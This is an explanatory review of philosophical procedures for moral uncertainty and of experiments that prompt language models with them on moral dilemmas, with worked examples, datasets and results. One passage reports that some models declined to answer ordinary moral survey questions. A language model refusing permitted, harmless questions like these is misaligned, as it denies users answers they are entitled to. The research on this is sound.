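# How moral-uncertainty procedures change language models' verdicts on moral dilemmas

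## Moral dilemmas, model verdicts and three procedures for moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right or wrong that remains even when one knows all the relevant facts. Someone may know exactly how a pig lived and died and still be unsure whether it is wrong to eat it. Philosophers have proposed procedures for deciding what to do when unsure in this way. One can follow the moral theory one finds most probable, weigh every theory by its probability, or imagine a parliament in which delegates representing the theories bargain and vote.

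Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions too, and anyone can write one of these procedures into a prompt. A *scaffold* is a set of instructions, in one or more prompts, that fixes the steps a model follows before giving a verdict. The *verdict* is the option the model finally endorses, not the reasons it gives. The question is whether such a scaffold makes verdicts steadier, closer to human and philosophical judgment, more hedged, or just worse. Nobody appears to have published a study that runs all three procedures as prompts on the same dilemmas. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments that only approximate one of the procedures, and how closely they do so matters a good deal.

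### Moral uncertainty and the theories in dispute

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare someone who is unsure what to wear because they do not know whether it will rain with someone who is unsure what to have for dinner because they do not know whether eating meat is wrong. The trolley problem can involve both kinds of uncertainty, factual and moral. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. The bystander may not know whether the lever still works, or whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five. An engineer could settle only the first question. Dilemmas written for experiments usually stipulate the facts, so that only the moral uncertainty is left.

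People cannot always tell whether their doubt is empirical or moral. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Sophie, who is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot say whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what makes something a person. They think it would be bizarre if she had to find out before deciding what to have for dinner, and they take this as a reason to use the same decision theory for both kinds of doubt. The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the project because they deny that a person's moral doubts change what she ought to do.

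Most of the experiments draw on a few families of moral theory. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset for testing models' grasp of ethics, defines utilitarianism as the view that an action is right if and only if it maximizes overall well-being. In deontology, rules and duties determine whether an act is required, permitted or forbidden. Virtue ethics recommends what a person of good character would do. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), gives the example of someone who rescues a drowning child without asking for payment. Contractualism, which philosophers associate above all with T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Two theories in the same family can disagree about whether to pull the lever, which causes a problem for one of the procedures.

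### The three procedures

A *credence* is the probability someone assigns to a moral theory being correct. An option's *choiceworthiness* is a number representing how good or bad it is according to one moral theory.

**My favorite theory** is the rule that an option is appropriate if and only if the theory with the highest credence permits it. Edward Gracely suggested the rule in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in detail in 2014. They added that if the favorite theory permits every option, one should use the next most credible theory. The rule is easy to apply and never requires comparing one theory's scores with another's.

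Its best-known weakness is that the answer depends on how you count theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Egoism then has more credence than any single variant, so the rule can require an act that this person is 90% sure is wrong. Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one only if you are certain you will never face a case where they disagree. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object with the example of a woman who gives utilitarianism 2% and spreads the other 98% over versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse-off count for more, at 1% each. Every version recommends the same option in this case, but they disagree in rare cases elsewhere, so they count as separate theories and the rule follows utilitarianism.

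Gustafsson has since abandoned the rule for a different reason. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes someone who splits her credence equally between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon shift it towards one of them by a small amount, ε. She will then choose between two options. The theory that comes out ahead scores the first at 5 and the other theory scores it at 1, while both score the second at 4. Under my favorite theory, she always takes the first option. Before she hears the argument, that plan has an expected value of 3 + 4ε on either theory, or 3.4 if the shift is 0.1, while always taking the second option has a value of 4. She would knowingly follow a plan that is worse on both theories than an available alternative.

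**Expected choiceworthiness** brings in the stakes. For an option A and theories T₁ to Tₙ,

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where C is the credence in a theory and CW is the choiceworthiness of the option according to it. The rule picks the option with the highest sum. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, its principal defenders, support it with a case in which Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Each of two options is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both. She should surely take the third, even though she is certain that it is, strictly speaking, wrong, and no rule that follows a single theory can get her there.

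The sum is meaningful only if the size of the gaps between scores is meaningful within each theory and a point on one theory's scale is worth a point on another's, which many philosophers doubt. The sum can also let a theory that almost nobody believes determine the decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) give the example of a firefighting robot that can either enter a room on the right, where one person has collapsed, or break into a room on the left, which may contain four people. Utilitarianism, with credence 0.99, scores left at −1 and right at −2. A strict deontology, with credence 0.01, scores left at −10,000 and right at −1,000. The sums are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right even though the theory with 99 percent of the credence favors left. Szabo and colleagues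 prove that the rule is as vulnerable to fanaticism as a procedure can be, and they propose replacing the weighted average with a weighted median or a trimmed mean.

A **moral parliament** is a procedure in which imaginary delegates bargain and vote on behalf of moral theories, with each theory given delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea; Newberry and Ord developed it and recommended *proportional chances voting*, in which each option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. This lottery gives even a large party a reason to bargain with a small one, because each vote for an option the large party strongly opposes makes that option more likely to win. But a lottery can also select an option that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord therefore propose that the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, and that the option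 with the most votes then wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, they can be assumed to believe in the lottery, whereas members of a real parliament would realize that it never takes place.

Bargaining matters most when there is a compromise to find. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates for a view on which only human welfare counts, 30 for the welfare of vertebrates, 10 for the welfare of all animals, and 20 for a flat prohibition on pork. My favorite theory selects the pork pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But a majority of the delegates strongly oppose the pie, the 10 delegates for all animals strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly objects to the lentils. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the lentils, although the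 example lacks the detail to prove it.

### A lever case with numbers

Suppose that the person at the lever has credence in three theories, and that leaving the lever alone scores 0 on each of them.

| Theory | Credence | Score for pulling | Credence × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 0.45 | −2 | −0.90 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | +4 | +1.40 |
| Contractualism | 0.20 | +1 | +0.20 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | +0.70 |

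My Favorite Theory favors not pulling the lever, because deontology has the highest credence and gives pulling a negative score. Expected choiceworthiness is +0.7 for pulling and 0 for not pulling, so maximizing it favors pulling. In a parliament of 100 members, a majority vote also favors pulling, with 35 utilitarians and 20 contractualists outvoting 45 deontologists. Under proportional chances voting, the probability of pulling is 0.55.

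Small changes to the inputs can matter as much as the choice of procedure. Moving six points of credence from deontology to utilitarianism reverses the verdict of My Favorite Theory, because utilitarianism then leads by 0.41 to 0.39. Dividing deontology's original 0.45 between two rival versions, at 0.225 each, also reverses it. That split does not affect expected choiceworthiness, but a change in scores can. If deontology scores pulling at −4 instead of −2, the sum drops to −0.2 and the verdict reverses. The vote does not depend on the size of the scores.

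The case is also a poor test of a parliament, because with two options and a single motion the delegates have nothing to trade. Each votes according to her own theory, so the result is the same as choosing the option most likely to be permissible, a rule called "my favorite option". A scaffold that lets delegates invent a third option, such as shouting a warning, gives them something to bargain about, but it also changes the dilemma. Most of the test material also offers exactly two options.

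### What the test material contains and what its labels record

A *label* is the answer, or the count of answers, that a dataset's makers attach to each item. Labels determine what "accuracy" can mean, and datasets of moral questions differ widely in their labels.

Trolley cases come with no correct answer, so a researcher can only compare a model's verdict with the share of people, or of philosophers, who would pull the lever. The same holds for Moral Machine, a website on which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. The site gathered tens of millions of choices from around the world, which record the preferences of a self-selected group of visitors.

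"Am I the Asshole" is a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on who was in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 of these stories with 626,714 votes. A vote can blame the author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or it can ask for more information. One author had shut the door on a salesman before he could speak, and all seven voters blamed the salesman. *Scruples* keeps the whole distribution of votes as well as the most common answer. The distribution matters because a 5–3 split and a unanimous eight give the same top label. The median story has only eight votes. In the development portion of the data, 54.4% of votes blame the other party and 29.8% blame the author, so a model that always blamed the other party would agree with more than half of the votes. *Scruples* also contains 10,000 pairs of actions for ranking.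 The label on each pair marks the *less* ethical action, which is easy to misread.

The ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples and deliberately excludes dilemmas. Hendrycks and colleagues had crowd workers relabel the items and threw out those with low agreement. The labels involve less moral theory than the subset names suggest. In the utilitarianism subset, the label records which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it, such as learning that you have cancer on your birthday or on your wedding day. A model could therefore master this subset without ever weighing five lives against one. In the deontology subset, the label records whether an excuse for ignoring a request, or a supposed duty of a role, is reasonable. The virtue subset asks whether a character trait fits a scenario, the justice subset whether a reason for unequal treatment or a claim about what someone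 deserves is reasonable, and the commonsense subset whether the narrator clearly should not have done something.

*Moral Stories* (2020) has even tidier items. Each contains a norm, a situation, an intention, one action that follows the norm and one that breaks it, and a consequence for each action. The writers started from the norm, so the label records whether an action follows a rule that nobody in the story disputes. Such datasets are useful for detecting when a scaffold leads a model away from an obvious answer, but they cannot show whether the scaffold works well on hard questions.

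*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) presents 1,360 everyday dilemmas that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote, each with two options. In one, a friend has worked hard on a dish that you dislike, and you can eat it or not. The dataset labels each option with the values behind it, here the friend's care and your honesty, but doesn't mark either option as right. A model's verdict therefore shows which values it favors, and an experimenter can check whether a scaffold changes that preference. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of dilemmas reflects GPT-4's leanings, with more than half involving truthfulness.

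*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) contains 345 more serious dilemmas, all written by humans, such as a doctor choosing who receives a kidney when one of the patients is a close friend. Each dilemma comes with 11 descriptions of a "Character A" who holds particular values, 3,795 in all, and the main question is whether that character would find the action acceptable, with "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" as the possible answers. "Ambiguous" is correct when the character endorses both sides equally, and GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, chose it in only 24% of those cases. Because the correct answer is based on the character's view, a high score shows that a model can work out what a character with given values would think, but not that the model's own verdict would be good.

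### How researchers collect a verdict

Researchers usually get a verdict from a language model by forced choice, in which the prompt states two options and asks for one. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested 28 models this way in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their survey has 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, which GPT-4 generated, and 680 without one, most of which another OpenAI model generated from 100 handwritten examples. The researchers reviewed both sets by hand. They gave each scenario to the models in six forms, combining three question templates with both orders of the options. They sampled answers to each form ten times for an ambiguous scenario and five times for a clear one, at a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in the output. Matching rules then assigned each answer to an option. Each model therefore gave 60 answers to an ambiguous scenario,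 so the result is a share, such as 80% for one option, instead of the single yes or no that one run would give.

The six forms matter because an even split can arise in two ways. A model that picks at random and a model that always picks whichever option comes first both average 50% over the six forms, but the second model's verdict reverses whenever the order of the options does. Scherrer and colleagues separate the two with a consistency score. They measure how far the distribution of answers under each form departs from the average over the forms, then subtract the mean departure from 1. With base-2 logarithms, the random model scores 1, the maximum, and the order-follower scores 0. The score measures sensitivity to wording, so uncertainty has to be measured separately.

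Some models declined to answer certain scenarios, so the researchers instructed them not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. They excluded any remaining invalid answers and recorded 0.5 when a model gave no valid answer to a form of a scenario. This convention is sensible for a survey of preferences, but it gives a model that will not answer the same score as one that is evenly split.

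Free-text answers are closer to how people use chatbots but harder to score, because a person or another model must interpret them. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values favored in models' short answers, including their choices on DailyDilemmas, with those favored in their long-form responses. A verdict can also differ from the reasoning within the same answer. Lee and colleagues print a passage in which the reasoning from the model Qwen3-32B weighs a customer's consent against a colleague's job and reaches "maybe" both ways, but the final answer is a flat no. Scoring only the verdict would miss the doubt in the reasoning.

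### Four measures, and two grades of evidence

*Consistency* is the degree to which a model gives the same verdict when only the framing changes. Framing is any feature of presentation (wording, order, labels, yes-or-no form) that should not alter the right answer. Consistency also covers stability over repeated runs of the same prompt, though this can vary separately. *Agreement* is the match between a model's verdicts and those of some group of people, and it means little unless the group is named. *Hedging* is any failure to commit fully to a verdict, whether through a refusal, a non-committal answer, or a verdict with stated doubts. *Deterioration* is a change for the worse compared with the same model without the scaffold, such as a wrong answer to a clear case or a verdict that contradicts the model's own arithmetic.

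These measures can conflict. A prompt that always produced "do not pull" would be perfectly consistent and free of hedging, but useless. A model that followed proportional chances voting in the lever case would pull in about 55 runs out of 100, so it would score barely better than a coin flip on a consistency test that counted repeated runs. Under Newberry and Ord's version, where the option with the most votes wins, the same model with the same credences would pull every time. A low stability score is therefore not evidence against a parliament unless one knows which voting rule the prompt contained.

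Evidence about one of the three procedures is *direct* when a scaffold takes a model through the whole procedure on a dilemma and someone records the verdict. *Substitute evidence* comes from a prompt that resembles one of the procedures but leaves out part of it. A *fixed-theory prompt* tells the model to reason from one named moral theory only, which is the last step of "my favorite theory", but it omits the step of finding out which theory is the favorite. A *multi-theory prompt* allows or requires the model to consult several theories, as expected choiceworthiness does, but doesn't specify how to combine them. A debate between characters with different moral outlooks resembles a parliament, but it leaves out part of that procedure unless the number of characters with each outlook reflects the credence given to it.

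*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) implemented expected choiceworthiness in full by combining the outputs of separate models, each based on a different normative theory. The combination fitted commonsense morality better than a single model did. But the study did the calculation outside any prompt and did not test moral dilemmas, and its experiment with human judges, who were doctoral students, used at most 16 pairs of sentences. It shows that expected choiceworthiness can be calculated from models' outputs, but gives only limited, indirect evidence of what a chatbot would decide in a trolley problem when asked to apply the procedure.

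### What a full implementation has to specify

The theory does not specify who should supply the credences. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord do not decide between the credences a person has and those she ought to have given her evidence. In the formal model of *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a credence is the degree of belief of the artificial agent or of its designer. For Szabo and colleagues, it measures how far a society supports the theory. *Accounting for Context* (2026) lets credences change with the situation. In one version of its firefighting case, utilitarianism has a weight of 0.2 for the left room and 0.6 for the right. The credences in a prompt can come from the user, a survey or the model itself. Using the model's own credences adds a source of error, because it may report 0.45 for deontology in one run and 0.39 in the next, and in the lever case that difference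 is enough to reverse the verdict under "my favorite theory".

The scores also need a source. My favorite theory requires only a list of the options the leading theory permits, and a simple vote requires only each theory's preference. Expected choiceworthiness requires a score for every option under every theory, and Szabo and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not specify where the scores come from. If the model supplies them, the timing matters, because scores written after it states a verdict may only rationalize that verdict.

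Either the model or a short program can then aggregate the figures. If the model does the arithmetic and states the verdict in its own text, the experimenter can check whether the verdict follows from the figures. Using a program removes the arithmetic errors, but the program then makes the final choice and the model only supplies the figures. The difference is especially large for proportional chances voting. A program can draw a random number and pull the lever with probability 0.55, whereas a model instructed to hold the lottery itself has to produce the outcome as text, and the instruction doesn't guarantee that it will answer "pull" 55 times in 100.

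## Prompts that commit the model to one moral theory

"My favorite theory" is the easiest of the three procedures to write as a prompt. The model first gives its credence in each theory on a list, for instance by dividing 100 points among them. It then picks the theory with the highest credence, reasons about the dilemma from that theory alone and gives a verdict. If that theory permits both options, as utilitarianism does when the choice is between one stranger and another, the model uses the theory with the next-highest credence.

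No published study appears to have run these steps in order. The closest match is one item in *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which gave three small open models a list of 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning and had them select the relevant ones before answering. One ground, "Monistic Commitment", tells the model to choose the framework it finds most defensible and to reason only within it. This is the "my favorite theory" procedure without numerical credences. But the models select several grounds at once (ten, in one example), so they can select this one together with another that tells them to combine frameworks. Compared with answering directly, selecting from the list raised one model's average score by 0.81 points and lowered the other two by 0.46 and 3.46. Those figures cover all the grounds together, so they are weak evidence about the effect of committing to one framework.

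Almost all the other evidence comes from fixed-theory prompts, in which the experimenter picks the theory. That choice can reverse the verdict. In the lever case, a model following My Favorite Theory should leave the lever alone, because it gives deontology the most credence. The same model should pull the lever if it is told to reason as a utilitarian. The model uses a single theory in both cases, but the utilitarian prompt violates My Favorite Theory, and an experimenter who never asked for the model's credences would not know that.

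When Neuman (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, asked models directly about their ethical principles, the answers were detailed, coherent and polished. Neuman notes that people manage the impression they make when they describe themselves, and that the models' reports show similar patterns. A model that describes itself as mostly deontological may be giving a respectable answer that has little to do with how it reaches verdicts. *On the attribution of confidence* (2024) raises the more basic worry that, even if language models have credences, the techniques researchers use to measure them may not track the truth, in which case most claims about a model's credences are false.

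### Structured or free-form, free or fixed

The best evidence on committing a model to one moral theory comes from Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. They tested the hypothesis that a model which keeps changing its moral theory halfway through an answer would do better if it stuck to one. They varied two features of the prompt independently.

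The prompts differed in structure and in choice of theory. The structured prompt made the model write out four steps before its answer: identify the key moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and integrate all this into a judgment. The free-form prompt left the layout to the model. Prompts also either let the model draw on any moral theories or fixed one of five: Kantian deontology, Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism, and David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from the rules that self-interested people would agree to in a bargain.

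Six OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) answered the same 100 scenarios in all four conditions. When the prompt committed the model to one theory, each model answered each scenario five times, once per theory, and the accuracy is the mean across the five theories.

| | Free choice of theories | One fixed theory | Effect of fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
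| Structured | 60.8% | 53.4% | −7.4 |
| Free-form | 53.8% | 54.0% | +0.2 |
| Effect of structure | +7.0 | −0.6 | |

The main result is that the effect of structure depended on whether the models could choose their theories. When they could, structure raised accuracy by 7.0 points, from 53.8% to 60.8%. When the prompt fixed the theory, structure lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, from 54.0% to 53.4%. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, is therefore 7.6 points. Huang and colleagues report 7.7 (p < 0.05), presumably from unrounded figures, and they find the pattern in five of the six models.

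The right-hand column is the relevant one for anyone considering adding "reason only as a Kantian" to a prompt. On average, answers with a fixed theory were no worse than answers to an ordinary free-form question. They were much worse only when compared with answers to a prompt that already led the model through several perspectives. In this experiment, committing the model to one theory wiped out the gain from that multi-perspective structure.

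The fixed theory was the dominant one in 96.2% of structured answers and 95.6% of free-form answers, so failure to follow the instruction can't explain the low scores. Huang and colleagues conclude that structure helps because it organizes deliberation across several theories, which they call "structured pluralism". But the third step of the structured prompt is to consider multiple perspectives. If that step stayed in place when the prompt fixed a theory, the model was told both to consider several perspectives and to use only one, and this contradiction may account for some of the loss. A structure written for a single theory (list the duties, see whether they conflict, decide which is stricter) might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

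### What the accuracy figures leave open

Averaging is the biggest problem in applying this result to My Favorite Theory. The 53.4% combines the theory a model may find most plausible with four others. Suppose the model's favorite scored 60.8%, the same as free choice, and the other four averaged 51.55%. The mean would still be (60.8 + 4 × 51.55) / 5 = 53.4%, even though My Favorite Theory would score no worse than free choice. The favorite could equally have scored below the mean. The experiment measures how much the score changes when a model must commit to a theory someone else picked, averaged over five theories, and Huang and colleagues have not released the data needed to separate them.

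Accuracy here also means agreement with the labels of existing datasets. The scenarios come from ETHICS, *Moral Stories* and Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday situations that people rated on a scale from very bad to very good. Many have obvious answers. For example, the ETHICS item "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" is labeled "acceptable". A strict Kantian verdict against a white lie would count as an error if the lie were labeled acceptable. The scores therefore don't show whether a model misapplied a theory or applied it correctly and reached a verdict that differs from common opinion.

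The mix of datasets also affects the scores. In a pilot with the structured prompt, the six models averaged 100% on Moral Stories, 78.5% on ETHICS and 30.9% on Social Chemistry 101. Social Chemistry 101 uses a five-point scale, and a model that answers "very bad" when the label is "bad" gets no credit. On some ETHICS items, the scoring software also could not interpret hedged verdicts such as "morally questionable". The number of scenarios is uncertain because the paper gives 100 in its description of the experiment but 300 (100 from each dataset) in its description of the data.

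The seven-point gap remains, but it concerns agreement with majority judgments about mostly everyday conduct. It would be rash to assume the same gap for the trolley problem, which has no label to match.

### What models do when nobody fixes the theory

The same paper tracks which theories models use when the prompt doesn't assign one. GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answered 1,200 scenarios with the four-step prompt. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among the five theories for each step, and the theory with the most points counted as dominant. The dominant theory changed between consecutive steps 55.4 to 57.7% of the time. Only 16.4 to 17.8% of answers had the same dominant theory in all four steps.

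In one example, someone tells their boyfriend to shut up during a game of Monopoly. The answer starts with the respect owed to him (deontology), then moves to the speaker's lack of malice (virtue ethics), his hurt feelings (utilitarianism), and finally the speaker's lack of empathy (virtue ethics again). Most people would reason about the quarrel in much the same way, and few would feel that they had switched moral theories.

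Some switches are only slight shifts in a mixture of theories, since the dominant theory averaged just 36 of the 100 points. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction to take multiple perspectives may have led to this.

The paper's two checks of whether the switches are reasonable gave very different results. Three human annotators made 90 judgments of individual switches and found them logically justified 94.4% of the time. An automated score for the same quality averaged between 0.185 and 0.191 out of 1. Answers with no switches automatically get a 1, and those alone contribute about 0.16 to 0.18 to the average, so the scoring model must have scored the actual switches close to zero. Without knowing which check to trust, one can't tell whether free choice produces careful deliberation or a list of considerations.

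Keeping one dominant theory throughout an answer did not by itself predict accuracy. Such answers matched the label 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for answers that switched theories at every step, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). For Llama, the answers that switched at every step matched the label more often.

Committing the model to one theory may also make its verdicts harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues challenged 40 earlier judgments by Llama and Qwen, using an argument from consequences, an appeal to experts and an emotional appeal on each. The models reversed or modified their position in 68.3% of attempts when the original answer had kept to one theory, and in 88.3% when it had drifted between theories. Most of the difference came from the argument from consequences, for which the rates were 40% and 80%. This is the best evidence in the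 data for commitment, but it isn't strong. The 120 attempts involve only 40 answers, and the models that kept to one theory did so without being told to. A model that keeps to a theory only because it was instructed to might change its position just as easily as one that drifts.

Some theories are also harder to hold a model to. In a further test on 90 scenarios, Huang and colleagues told the same three models to use only one theory. When the prompt named utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics, that theory was dominant in more than 95% of the steps, compared with 82.7% for contractualism and 81.4% for contractarianism. When GPT-5 was told to reason as a contractarian, its answers still scored 20.9 points for contractualism and 20.6 for utilitarianism. A model that favors contractualism could therefore be harder to commit to its preferred theory than one that favors utilitarianism. Models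 can also apply a single theory inconsistently. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) found contradiction rates of up to 78% between answers under the same theory, on three small open models.

### Ten framings of the trolley problem

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed-theory prompts on 27 trolley problems with 14 models from six companies, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt described the model as an ethics expert and required a yes or no followed by an explanation. In nine versions of the prompt, the expert was guided by a particular outlook, such as utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, egoism, loyalty to family or obedience to the law. The default version specified no outlook. Each model answered each problem once per version, for a total of 3,780 answers, or 378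 per version.

The problems come from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online collection on which the public has voted more than 100 million times. The first is the original trolley problem, in which 73% of voters would pull the lever. Later ones include a choice between a cat and five lobsters, and a trolley that rolls on for eternity. Pulling the lever does not always save more lives, so the rate of pulling is a poor measure of how utilitarian the verdicts are.

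| Framing | Pulls the lever | Explanation conflicts with answer | Distance from voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% | 0.73 |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% | 0.77 |
| None | 66% | 8% | 0.76 |

The overall rate differed by 19 points between the utilitarian and deontological framings, or about 72 of 378 answers. Naming deontology barely changed the overall rate compared with naming no theory, but it did change particular cases. For example, every model would sacrifice itself to save five people when no theory was named, while under deontology the models gave that answer 69% of the time.

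Deontology also produced the most conflicts between explanation and answer. Ding and colleagues report that the models cited a rule against harming innocent people but chose by consequences when the stakes were high. Under the "my favorite theory" procedure, this is a failure of the last step, because the verdict no longer comes from the chosen theory. The format may be partly responsible. It puts the answer before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand commits to a verdict before writing out what deontology implies. Asking for the reasoning first would be an easy change to test.

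The last column, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is harder to interpret. It is 0 when the models split between yes and no exactly as the voters do, and grows as the two splits diverge. Utilitarianism is furthest from the voters, which Ding and colleagues attribute to models accepting bribes under that theory. But their main text reports that models accepted a bribe only under egoism and family loyalty, while their appendix shows 41% accepting under utilitarianism. The human figures also conflict, with 82% of the public favoring self-sacrifice in the text and 38% in the table of votes.

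The measure itself may explain part of the distance. Suppose all 14 models pull the lever in the original problem. The divergence from the models to the voters, using natural logarithms, is then ln(1/0.73), or about 0.31, even though every model sides with the majority of voters. A framing that makes models more unanimous can therefore increase their divergence from human voters without changing any majority verdict. These figures don't show whether the utilitarian prompt led models to unpopular conclusions or just made them agree with one another.

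### The dispute over the rule

One argument for the "my favorite theory" rule is that many people already follow it. They call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to do what their theory requires, even though they would admit that it might be wrong. People who follow the rule also avoid "value pumps", sequences of choices that each look right at the time but together leave a person worse off, provided the favorite theory is not itself vulnerable to them.

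The main attraction of following a single theory is that it avoids comparing one theory's scores with another's. Gustafsson likens the problem to finding an exchange rate between currencies when nothing fixes the rate. Total utilitarianism scores an act by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism scores it by the mean. An act that gives one person in a population of a billion one more unit of well-being adds 1 to the sum and a billionth to the mean. If a unit of total well-being counts the same as a unit of average well-being, average utilitarianism will almost never affect a decision, and any other rate looks arbitrary. But neither experiment compares the single-theory rule with a prompt that requires scores, so neither shows that avoiding the comparison leads to better verdicts.

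The standard objection is that the rule ignores stakes. In Gustafsson's example, the first option is better by one unit according to the favorite theory, and the second is better by three according to the other, yet the rule selects the first. Defenders reply that calling three more than one assumes a way to compare units across theories, which we don't have. Gustafsson thinks this reply works. But he gave up the rule because of a different argument, which uses only comparisons within each theory, so the reply doesn't answer it. Replacing the favorite theory with a simple vote doesn't avoid this argument, because it also counts against several other methods that don't compare units across theories. These include picking the option most likely to be right and the Borda rule, which adds up each option's rank across theories.

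Ding and colleagues' deontology result is indirectly relevant to the objection from stakes. Their models were told to be guided by deontology but still abandoned the rule against harming innocents when enough was at stake. Whether that seems sensible or merely a failure to follow instructions may depend on whether one accepts the rule. Either way, a prompt to ignore stakes may have to overcome a model's strong tendency to consider them.

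Gustafsson's argument is stronger if a model states new credences for each dilemma. In his case the rule's plan was worth 3 + 4ε, against 4 for the alternative, with the 4ε included because a good new argument is more likely to favor the true theory. If the credences change only because the model's output varies from run to run, the change carries no information and that term disappears. The plan is then worth 5 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 3. Huang and colleagues' data give some reason to expect such uninformative changes. All three models' answers most often ended in deontology on deontology items and in virtue ethics on virtue items, so credences stated after reading a dilemma may reflect what the dilemma is about. It would be safer to ask for the credences beforehand and keep them fixed across cases.

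Another complaint is that the rule ignores minority views even when they hold much of the credence. In the lever case, it leaves five people to die because 45% of the credence opposes pulling the lever, although the other 55% favors it. The factorial experiment offers some support for this complaint, since structured answers did worse when the prompt excluded all theories but one. But the free condition had no credences and no method for combining theories, so a rule that weighted minority views by their exact credence might do better or worse than free choice.

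The data are most relevant to the problem of how to count theories. Gustafsson answers two objections based on the example of a woman who has 98% credence in prioritarianism, but splits it among so many versions that utilitarianism, at 2%, is her favorite theory. One objection is that she should do what is most likely right, but Gustafsson replies that this rule is itself open to value pumps. The other is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. Gustafsson replies that this requires a principled way to group theories, and that my favorite theory can then be applied with the same grouping. This is a neat philosophical answer, but someone writing a prompt has to list the theories, and the answer doesn't supply a principle for doing so.

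The list of theories used to classify a model's answers can determine which theory comes out as the favorite. In the pilot, Huang and colleagues classified the last step of 1,799 answers as contractualist in 35.5% of cases, deontological in 34.6% and contractarian in 10.6%. These are frequencies of use, not credences, but if they were treated as credences, the top two theories would be nearly tied. Combining the two social-contract theories would give them a clear lead, with 46.1%. The classifier's definition of contractualism was also based on relationships, empathy and protecting the vulnerable, which Huang and colleagues admit is closer to the ethics of care than to Scanlon. In the main study, they scored the answers again with a list of five broader theories and a different points scale. GPT-5's last step stayed mostly deontological, but Llama's changed from virtue ethics to consequentialism,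 the broader family that includes utilitarianism.

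## Prompts that score theories and weigh them by credence

Expected choiceworthiness doesn't require choosing a favorite theory, so its verdicts depend much less on how one counts theories, but it requires many more numbers. The model has to list the options, score each one under every theory and put the scores on a common scale before anyone can weight them by credence and add them up. Even two options and three theories require six scores and three credences.

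No published study appears to have put all of these steps into a prompt and recorded the model's verdicts on moral dilemmas. Researchers have combined scores from separate theories outside the model and compared such scores with human ones, and one group told models to balance two theories without saying how. We can also work out from the arithmetic alone where the procedure is fragile.

### Listing and scoring the options

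The model can choose an option only if it lists it. A trolley problem supplies its two options, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague may not have thought of talking to the colleague first. If the model sums the credence-weighted scores without rescaling them, adding an option never changes how the others compare, because each total depends only on that option's own scores. With some ways of rescaling, an added option can change that comparison.

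When a model selects several theories, it may leave some of them out of its reasoning. Lee and colleagues let models choose from 37 grounds, including probabilistic moral uncertainty and maximizing expected value, so a model could in principle select this procedure. But the models often selected grounds and then didn't use them. In one case, a fire chief in Oregon had assumed that he and his firefighters could keep the wood from trees they had cut down. The question was whether punishing him would be acceptable to someone who values both ethical public service and forgiveness for honest mistakes. Qwen3-4B selected ten grounds but mentioned only two, both about upholding standards, and answered yes when the correct answer was "ambiguous". A table with a cell for every theory and option would at least make such omissions visible.

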